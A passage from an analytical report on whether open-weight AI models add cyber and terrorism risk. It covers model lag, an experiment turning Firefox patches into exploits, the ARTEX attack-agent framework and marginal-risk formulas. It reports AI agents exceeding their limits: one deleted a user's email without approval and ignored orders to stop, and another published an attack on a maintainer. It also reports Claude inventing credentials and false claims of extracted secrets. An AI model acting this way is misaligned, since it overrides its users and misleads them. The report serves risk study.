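This difference also weakens an argument that sceptics made earlier in the year. According to Epoch AI, they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts, but GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could ban anyone it caught misusing it.

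### How long is the lag?

| Tester | Open model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several hacking tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

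Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is at the long end of the range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined many hacking tests into one index and found that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

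The estimates agree fairly well, considering that the testers used different exercises, but they differ on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI finds an average general lag of four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its hacking lag. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. It rated the model as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a general lag of six months compared with four for hacking. The general lag also depends on the measure used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in early December. A lag measured on general tests is therefore only a rough guide to the lag in hacking.

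The table measures lags from one release to another, and an open model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out. If no better open model appears for three months, people who depend on open weights fall three months further behind. Developers also have their closed models before the public does, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than any figure in the table.

The danger from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI judged in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July while open models had become more capable. Defenders had about as many months of warning as before, but they had to prepare for stronger attacks.

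### Six Firefox releases and the patch gap

The builders of a cyber range plant its weaknesses, but an experiment that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 used software with real users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 against Mozilla's Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users.

The experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between when a developer publishes a fix for a flaw and when users receive it. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as Mozilla publishes it, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Users still have the flaw until they get the update. Security experts have long known about this weakness, but few attackers could exploit it because doing so took either a lot of time and expertise or access to a restricted model.

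GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Ament and colleagues allowed it up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours. In each case, a user would have exposed files on their computer, possibly including saved passwords, just by loading a web page. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The team paid outside companies to run the model, and those companies could have noticed the attacks, but none of their safeguards interrupted the work.

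This is stronger evidence than a test on a range, because nobody had planted the flaws. But the $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including the cost of building a realistic offline copy to attack, which is at least about $17,000 for each of the six versions. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would not have $100,000 to spend on experiments and might not know which ones to run.

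The preparation may also be the easiest part to spread. Once one person has a working set-up, each further attack costs about $1,000, and anyone who bought the set-up would not have to repeat the research. Until someone packages the set-up for sale, the attack is at stage two, a demonstration by experts, but close to stage three.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team had spent around another $100,000. Ament and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, because better instructions or a stronger open model, possibly Kimi K3.1 Pro, might have succeeded. Still, the failure shows that success against one well-maintained browser doesn't automatically carry over to another.

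The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also depended on a second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder. Both browsers now send out updates every week, but a model that needs 12 hours can still finish before the next update.

The experiment ended once the page had read a file in an offline copy of the browser. A criminal would also have to bring victims to the page, make money from what it collected and avoid arrest. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, told Axios in June that many of the AI-made exploits researchers had found in real use "just aren't that good right now". He thought attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their wish to attack on a larger scale. He was speaking before GLM-5.3 existed. The models have improved since then, but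 attackers' skill in using them may not have.

### When does an attack become affordable?

Open models are already cheaper to run than the closed ones they match. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

A simple formula estimates when a falling price will bring an attack within a given budget. Suppose the attack costs C today and its price falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C divided by r multiplied by itself t times, or C / rᵗ. Setting this equal to a budget B and solving for t gives

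t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of the Firefox attack fell at that rate, it would go from $1,000 to $10 in ln(100) / ln(13), or about 1.8 years. Only the ratio of the two prices matters, so the $100,000 research bill would shrink to $1,000 in the same time.

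A professional criminal gang can already afford $1,000 for an attempt, so a drop to $10 mainly lets it make more of them. A budget of $10,000 would pay for a thousand attempts instead of ten. A teenager with pocket money could afford an attempt only at the lower price.

The answer of 1.8 years is rough, partly because nobody knows r for hacking, and Epoch AI's figure comes from general benchmarks. The wait would be 2.9 years if prices fell fivefold a year, and 1.2 years if they fell fiftyfold. The rates implied by AISI's prices vary widely. GLM-5.2 came four months after Opus 4.6 and cost about 2.5 times less per task, which works out at roughly 15-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. V4-Pro came five months after Opus 4.5 and cost about 45 times less, which works out at some 9,000-fold a year and is hardly believable as a trend. Prices drop in jumps when a company releases a new model,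 and a company may sell below cost to win customers.

The formula also covers only the cost of computing, not the attacker's time and skill, which don't become 13 times cheaper every year. And it assumes that the target stays the same, but Mozilla had already fixed one of the flaws behind the most recent attacks before Epoch AI published its results. Hardly anyone will still be using October's version of Firefox by the time anyone can repeat the October attack for $10. A $10 attack in 2028 would have to work against that year's browsers, whose developers will have had two more years to search for flaws with the same cheap models.

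## Who is causing harm with open models and agents?

By autumn 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI agents against real companies and governments, and they got much of the software free. The models behind those agents are harder to identify. This matters because free agent software can run on a closed model, in which case the attack is not evidence about open-weight models.

### Espionage with a closed model

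In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its closed model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with ordinary open-source security tools. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign, such as when to go from scouting a network to breaking in.

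The hackers probably depended on those people more than a 10 to 20% share of the work suggests, because someone had to notice Claude's mistakes. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Anthropic admitted that Claude had made up usernames and passwords and had claimed to extract secrets that were in fact public.

No one has reported that an open-weight model was involved. Anthropic could describe the campaign in such detail because the hackers used its own service, where it could study their requests and then close their accounts.

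ICAEW's article also mentions a Google research paper from around that time, which found that existing AI attack tools were not very successful and were still being tested. A year later, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) made an "already here" claim in its headline and promoted Google's AI defence products. Google gains from alarm about such attacks, but it also sold security products in 2025, so its change of view probably reflects more than marketing.

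### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

The harness changed most visibly in between. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents plans and carries out the steps. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. The developer said it was for authorised tests, but criminals and spies were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Some intrusions went from the first look at a target to administrator-level access in under three hours.

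The clearest damage was in South Korea, where financially motivated attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI's other main example is an attack on ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack.

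Versions of the FBI's alert differ on the size of the ConnectWise attack. One says that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (the separate accounts of ConnectWise's customers). The version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says that it led to "attempted sign-ins" at that many. An attempted sign-in may have done no damage, so the figure is best read as the number of accounts the attackers tried to access.

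The European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October. Payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to take several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand. Its spokesman called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool, which Politico identified as ARTEX. Neither the spokesman nor Politico named a model. It was the first attack with an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

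McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, counted twenty related incidents that companies had disclosed in about three weeks, on top of nine from October. Both work for the security company Wiz, where requests for help from hacked organisations had tripled. They linked one operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. In one successful attack, this operator copied credentials and private source code and gained full control of a system that ran the victim's applications. Wiz sells protection against such attacks. It also belongs to Google, so the two companies' warnings are not independent. McCarthy and Ramati caution against treating all use of ARTEX as a single campaign, because it has hundreds of modified copies and many unrelated users.

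Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the spring rate. AI is a suspected factor in many of the breaches, and Greig lists Japanese financial institutions among ARTEX's victims. However, if attackers break into one supplier, each of its customers may have to file a report, so the number of separate attacks could have grown much less than the number of reports.

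People also suspected AI in incidents where nobody had found it to be involved. The FBI published its ARTEX alert on 13 November, during a run of failures that included a Microsoft 365 outage and an hours-long halt to flights across the United States. Stanton (2026) points out in *What is ARTEX?* that officials did not link any of these failures to ARTEX, to AI or even to a cyberattack.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

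On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said attacks had become cheaper because of freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models hosted on someone else's service.

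The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that attackers used agents to exploit weaknesses faster, but none of the weaknesses were new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold inside a network. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones may be quieter.

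The FBI seems to disagree about skill. It says in its alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex operations against many targets. The two agencies may be describing different attackers. A tool that offers a typical criminal nothing new can still bring a beginner up to that criminal's level. It can also let an experienced group attack fifty organisations in the time it once needed for one. If one in fifty has an easily exploited weakness, the group can now expect to find it without becoming more skilled. Neither agency has published figures that separate new attackers from existing ones who have become more active.

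Three weeks earlier, British officials had sounded less certain that attacks were rising. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly exploiting old flaws rather than the newly found ones. The NCSC had similarly forecast in an earlier assessment that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes by 2027.

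On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to a whole class of tools. The new warning's title, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), sounds more alarming than it should because US agencies now call all AI "Super Intelligence" under an executive order from September, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The FBI describes "largely automated" campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It doesn't name victims or count incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), so the warning is good evidence that the attacks are widespread but not of how much harm they did.

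### How much did the agents do alone?

According to the FBI, ARTEX needs little human involvement once a user has set the objective. ThreatRoundup adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. ARTEX still meets this reference's definition of a harmful autonomous system, because nobody directs each damaging action. The Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly had about the same degree of autonomy.

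Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to run the models that searched for more credentials. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said such frameworks had moved from experiments to sustained operations with "minimal human intervention". The cycle still depended on people who wanted the credentials and had set it up. But they did not have to pay for the models, one of the few running costs of an attack, so price estimates for a successful break-in matter little to them.

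The agents could also be careless. Many labelled their own activity as a security test, in account names and elsewhere, which helped investigators recognise them. A human attacker would be unlikely to do this. It suggests that some operators either did not check what the agents were doing or did not care, and both are consistent with a high degree of autonomy.

### Which models did the attackers use?

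The FBI has partial information about which models attackers use with ARTEX. Analysts who examined copies of ARTEX under attackers' control most often found Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers apparently liked the Flash models' low cost and reasonable ability, and the models showed no visible safeguards when a user described the work as a penetration test. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so open-weight models have very probably contributed to real attacks.

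The attackers may not have needed the weights. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to "external LLM providers", meaning companies that run a model and charge for its use. An attacker who uses DeepSeek's model this way does not download the weights, and the provider could in principle see the requests and close the account, as Anthropic did in 2025. The harm then comes from a cheap service with weak safeguards and poor monitoring, which could happen with a closed model too. Open weights still matter indirectly, because any company can host a published model, and competition between hosts keeps the price down.

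The sample is also unusual in that analysts could study these copies partly because ARTEX's control page was open to the internet by default and many users never secured it. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported that the internet-scanning company Censys had found 1,465 machines with exposed copies, and the FBI cited more than 1,600 soon afterwards. ThreatRoundup gives a figure of 8,427 for the whole period from June to late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on 8 October. Some copies belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The attackers in the sample left their own control panels unsecured, and they may well choose models differently from more careful attackers.

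### Why the record is lopsided

A company that runs a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* (Raj, 2026) reports that the share Anthropic rated as medium or high risk had risen from 33% to 56% in a year. No one can do a comparable analysis for a model that people run on their own computers, because nobody holds the records.

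The effect on the record can be large. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with downloaded ones. If the closed providers detect and report 40 of theirs, while investigators manage to identify the model in 5 of the others, the public record shows eight closed-model attacks for every open-model one. The true numbers are equal. In general,

recorded ratio = true ratio × (detection rate for closed models / detection rate for open models)

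and nobody knows either detection rate. A long list of attacks with Claude therefore doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than an open model, and a short list of attacks with downloaded models doesn't show that they are safe.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the best attackers can do, because they may deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid being watched. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can tell whether unseen attackers exist. The rise from 33% to 56% is also hard to interpret. It could mean that attackers became more dangerous, that Anthropic became better at recognising the dangerous ones, or that the less serious ones moved elsewhere.

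Victims can fill some of the gap, because they notice damage whichever model caused it. Reports from agencies such as the NCSC are therefore more useful for comparing years than any AI company's list of banned accounts. But victims don't see the attacker's software. After the attack on the European Commission, investigators could reportedly identify the harness, but the public still doesn't know which model was used.

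Closed providers also choose which cases to publish. A company may want to look vigilant or to warn the public about a competitor's open models, and it may be less keen to describe an attack it missed.

### Agents that individuals set loose

In the cases described so far, the people using the agents intended harm. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, has led to a different kind of incident, in which someone starts an agent for an ordinary purpose and it does something they did not ask for.

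In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the free charting software Matplotlib, described one such case on his blog. An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun had submitted a change to the software's code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then researched him and published an article attacking his character and motives. The damage to his reputation was limited, partly because he responded publicly.

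The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The owner said that the project was a social experiment, that nobody had told the agent to write the article, and that nobody had read it before it appeared. If this is true, the agent chose both the target and the method, which is more than ARTEX's agents usually do. But only the owner could confirm it, and the owner had an obvious reason to blame the software. The owner also reported switching between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. It is unclear whether any of those models had open weights.

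Later that month Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email, though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. It ignored the messages she sent from her phone to stop it, and she had to run to the computer it was on. The agent apparently did this because it had lost her instruction while condensing a long history. Here the victim was the user, and again nothing indicates that the agent used an open-weight model.

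Neither case involved a crime on the scale of the South Korean thefts, but both show that agents can cause harm without anyone intending it. The "already here" argument assumes that someone wants the harmful result. Accidents like these require only that many people run agents with access to email, code or a public website, and that a few of those agents go wrong. The harm depends on what the owner has connected, so an agent with access to a bank account could do more damage than one with access to a blog.

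### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and favours open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same threshold of hacking ability, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He thought an open Mythos would have led to more incidents by accelerating existing trends, but would not have caused a sudden jump in risk. Warnings about open weights were in effect testable predictions, and he expected them to turn out to be wrong.

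People in the industry called the rush of newly disclosed critical flaws and reported hacks that followed "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument and the many replies to it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Some critics had objected that nobody in the AI safety community had predicted a true disaster, but Lambert found at least one prominent person who had. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written, more guardedly, that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was more accurate.

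Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and no expert on cybersecurity. He conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the safety community who had described a new era of instability without exaggerating it. He still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, citing Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

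Lambert's revision doesn't mention a weakness in the original argument. Mythos appeared in April, and GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months later. In between, selected organisations used Mythos to find and fix flaws in widely used software. If GLM-5.3 did little harm in September, that may be partly because defenders had already fixed the flaws it would have found. Releasing Mythos's weights in April would have given attackers the same abilities before defenders had fixed any of those flaws. The mild effect of GLM-5.3's release is therefore some evidence about releasing a model after a delay, but much weaker evidence about releasing one immediately.

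A month was also too short a wait for public evidence. The European Commission detected the attack against it on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, so anyone looking for signs of harm in between would have missed one of the year's most prominent cases.

The surge supports Lambert's argument more than it seems to. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, the FBI found cheap DeepSeek models in most of the attackers' copies that it knew about, and the NCSC saw only familiar weaknesses. None of this required a model as good as Mythos. A Lawfare article makes a related point about Kimi 2.5, an earlier open model that did well on structured hacking tasks compared with closed models only about two months older. If weaker open models were already very useful to attackers, a stronger one adds less risk than it would if they didn't exist. But Kimi 2.5 was worse than those closed models at finding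 and exploiting flaws, the part of an attack where open models helped least. Mythos stood out at this, so an open version would have added most there.

Lambert also read the strain on emergency response teams as a sign of "the system working", because people and money were flowing in to fix the problem. This may be right for now, but a system can be working and still be at capacity, and McCarthy and Ramati describe demand across the industry as overwhelming. The evidence to early December favours Lambert on his own test, the failure of public infrastructure. The FBI reports attacks on infrastructure sectors but has not described any sector that failed as a result.

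### What has reached regular use?

For criminals and state-backed groups, free agent software that breaks into poorly protected networks is at stage five. The NCSC, the FBI, Amazon and Wiz all describe repeated attacks by unrelated groups over several months, and together they report many different victims. The two government agencies, unlike some of the other sources, have nothing to sell.

Open-weight models are probably at stage five in the same attacks, given how common DeepSeek's models were in the exposed copies of ARTEX. This is uncertain because those copies came from careless users, who may not be typical of attackers. There is much less evidence for the narrower claim that attackers regularly run downloaded models on their own machines, where nobody can watch. Anyone can obtain such a model, which puts it at stage three, and it would be surprising if no criminal had used one. But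 the public evidence doesn't establish how often this happens, and for the reasons above it may never do so.

Attacks in which an open-weight model finds a new flaw and builds a working exploit for it remain at stage two. Epoch AI's team did this with Firefox, but the NCSC observed that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, which suggests that most attackers had not done the same by late November. They may not have needed to while the old weaknesses still worked.

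If the accounts from MJ Rathbun's owner and Yue are accurate, agents that harm people without being asked to are at stage four. Such incidents may be common by now, since most people whose agent deletes the wrong files have no reason to report it publicly.

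## Why are some feasible attacks rare, and how is the gap measured?

Criminals were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. Drones that choose their own targets have been technically possible for years, yet no non-state actor is confirmed to have killed anyone with one. The reason for this difference matters for any forecast, because a fall in price may immediately make an attack common if expense was what kept it rare, but changes little if hardly anyone wants to carry it out.

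### Attacks that don't pay

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why so many internet users are easy to attack, yet most seem to get through each year unharmed. Security experts often think in terms of the weakest link: a defender has to fix every weakness because an attacker needs only one. This is sensible advice for someone with a determined personal enemy, but a criminal who attacks a million strangers has to make money on average.

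In their example, a thief can sometimes get into a bank account with the name of the owner's dog. Suppose, with invented figures, that each name costs $1 to find and that one name in 20,000 opens an account with $2,000 in it. A thief who targets a million people would spend $1 million to steal a total of $100,000 from 50 victims, a loss of $900,000.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that criminals who prey on the general public need techniques that scale. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* defines a scalable attack as one whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims. A targeted attack takes work for each victim, so it is profitable only against people who are visibly worth much more than average.

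AI agents can do much of the work that each victim used to require. If an agent finds each dog's name for 5 cents, the same thief spends $50,000 and makes a $50,000 profit, although the banks' security hasn't changed. The thief breaks even at 10 cents a name. An attack can therefore stay rare for years while its cost falls, then suddenly become common once the cost drops below the break-even price.

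Something like this seems to have happened to hacking in 2026. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that attackers were keeping to established techniques because these still worked and were profitable. In November, attackers were exploiting the same kinds of weaknesses, but agents had made it cheap to target many more organisations.

Profit explains much less about terrorism, because a terrorist doesn't need to break even.

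### Familiar weapons, new advisers

Terrorists have limited budgets and can't risk many failures. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that they have historically preferred cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable technology over anything highly sophisticated. It adds that many of the AI threats analysts expect remain hypothetical.

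Open AI tools already meet three of those four conditions, but they are not yet reliable, at least for target selection, which two armies in Ukraine have struggled with. The preference for familiar weapons may reflect a reasonable judgement that the software doesn't work well enough yet, more than habit. If so, the preference could change when the software improves.

Terrorists have also been quick to adopt AI for other purposes. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Boko Haram and Islamic State's West African branch have specialised AI units and internal AI training, according to ADF Magazine, and use services such as ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. A former commander described using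 AI to learn how to jump over trenches on motorcycles, The Decoder reports in *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

Juelich found that this use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Interviews are good evidence of what the fighters asked AI to do but weaker evidence of how much it helped, since the fighters may not know how they would have managed without it.

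A chatbot is easy to adopt because it costs almost nothing to try and improves methods a group already uses. A new weapon takes money and testing, and the group has to trust it to work in an attack that the group may get only one chance to make. This could explain why the same organisations have adopted AI so fast but have not adopted autonomous weapons. Open weights had little to do with much of the AI adoption so far, since it involved ChatGPT and Grok, which are services that companies run.

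Analysts mostly expect existing patterns of terrorism to continue. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as extremists exploit AI features in everyday software. Broekaret and Clarke think that AI makes the worst cases worse but only moderately raises the danger from more likely attacks. They note that tools that make planning easier are especially useful to decentralised movements such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose followers often act alone.

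### Skill, motive and arrest

Money and scientists don't guarantee practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo had both, yet its nerve gas attack in Tokyo killed 13 people, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. That toll is terrible, but small for a nerve agent released on crowded trains. The 2025 laboratory trial fits this explanation, because beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without it. The explanation applies much less to work done entirely on a computer, and it will weaken if models get better at coaching people through manual tasks.

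Mass attacks are probably rare mainly because few people want to kill large numbers of strangers. This explanation is also the hardest to test, because people who want to do so but never act leave no record. Those who do act usually have simpler methods available. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that conventional attacks are the most likely form of AI-enabled terrorism, and that AI companies should take them about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. If so, AI could make terrorism deadlier without anyone building an autonomous weapon.

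Motive depends partly on means. A person who would never spend two years building a weapon might use one that took an afternoon to build. Easier tools could therefore increase both the number of people who seriously intend an attack and the number who succeed.

Police also stop some attacks. They intervened in all five recent drone plots by domestic extremists that Paterson and Khalil listed. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It opens with the August 2026 arrest of a Montreal teenager whom police suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help. These cases are evidence that some people are trying to carry out attacks.

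Open models may help attackers more by making them harder to catch than by making them more capable. A company can notice a plotter's questions to its chatbot and tell the police, but it never sees questions to a downloaded model. A trial that records only whether people finish a task would not measure this advantage.

Finally, some attacks may go unrecognised, for example when nobody checks the software on a single drone. This might hide a few small incidents, but it can't explain why there have been no large ones.

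### When feasibility did become mass use

Almost nothing held back the use of open AI models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes pictures from text, came out in August 2022. By May 2024, people had widely used modified versions to make such images, including of real people, according to Princeton Engineering (2024). Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Misuse of Stable Diffusion became widespread in less than two years, whereas Islamic State needed four to six years to kill someone with a consumer-type drone.

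Closed models contributed too, but their developers could respond. When people used a Microsoft model to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift, the company quickly fixed the model, which nobody could do for the copies of Stable Diffusion.

Nobody knows the full scale of the abuse. Bengio and colleagues describe it as well documented but say that systematic data on its frequency and severity are still limited. The evidence for mass use comes from the many cases and tools that investigators keep finding.

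Several conditions made this misuse easier than an attack with a weapon:

- The whole task happens on one computer, with no materials to buy and no later step that can fail.
- The user can see at once whether it worked, and another attempt costs almost nothing.
- Someone more skilled has already modified the model and shared the result.
- Many people have a motive, such as sexual interest, revenge or money, and there are too many of them for the police to pursue.
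- The victim has no defence comparable to a software update.

Hacking with free AI agents largely meets the first three conditions, but organisations can defend their networks, and a criminal who gets in still has to turn the access into money. An armed drone that picks its own targets meets almost none of the conditions, since it needs hardware, explosives and test flights, and a failed attempt can end in prison. Image abuse is therefore a poor guide to how fast such weapons will spread, though a much better one to other harms that one person can cause from a computer for next to nothing.

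### Putting the explanations into a formula

A simple formula combines most of these explanations:

expected incidents per year = people with intent × share who try × chance of success

Motive determines how many people intend to attack. Cost, habit and fear of arrest affect what share of them try, and skill and policing affect their chance of success. The multiplied-steps model calculates that chance by multiplying the chances of completing each step. In an invented three-step project, the chance of success was 0.03 without AI and 0.135 with it.

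Suppose that 1,000 people in a country want to carry out a certain attack and that 1% of them try in a given year, once each. If each of the ten attempts has a 0.03 chance of success, the expected number of incidents is 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. If AI raises the chance to 0.135, the expected number rises to 1.35 a year. If twice as many people also try because the method is easier, it rises to 2.7, which is nine times the original figure even though each attempt is only 4.5 times as likely to succeed.

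An average chance of success can hide differences between the people making the attempts. The ten attempts might come from one expert with a 0.3 chance and nine beginners with no chance at all, which also gives 0.3 incidents a year. If AI does nothing for the expert but gives each beginner a 0.1 chance, the total rises to 1.2 incidents a year, and beginners account for 0.9 of them. A small trial might well find no effect, because a beginner with AI would still fail nine times in ten.

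Expected harm is the number of incidents multiplied by the average damage of each. This formula leaves out harm that nobody intended. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that four developers, including OpenAI and Google, had rogue agents that broke into hundreds of company and government systems in 2026. For such accidents, the relevant numbers are how many agents are running and how often one goes wrong.

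### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the difference between the expected harm with and without the release. In the example, AI adds 1.05 incidents a year compared with having no AI. But suppose people can already download a model that raises the chance of success to 0.12. There would then be 1.2 incidents a year without the new release and 1.35 with it. The new model adds only 0.15, even though its abilities are the same in both comparisons.

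Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this kind of comparison into a framework with six steps. An analyst should:

1. specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how
2. establish how large the risk already is without open models
3. establish which defences already exist
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk
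5. ask how easily people could defend against the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

They applied the framework to earlier research on misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk. "Marginal" here means "additional", and a marginal risk can be very large. For example, a study might show that a language model gives out information about dangerous pathogens. If the same information is easy to find online, the study has found a risk but has not shown that the model adds to it.

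How much ability a new open model adds depends on which models it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. On questions about practical biology, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. By that comparison, OpenAI was about to give everyone nearly the best ability it had. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already scored about as well, so the release added little compared with what was already public.

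Zhang points out that such comparisons are hard to interpret without a shared baseline, and that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. A model might greatly help a patient amateur with money without helping a trained chemist at all. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. This would make results easier to compare, though it would not show how many such attackers exist.

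A more basic objection is that small increases add up. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each release raises the rate of incidents by 10% over the previous level. Every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after the tenth release the rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.78 incidents a year, about 2.6 times the original rate. Each company's baseline already included the earlier increases, so none of the ten assessments recorded the total.

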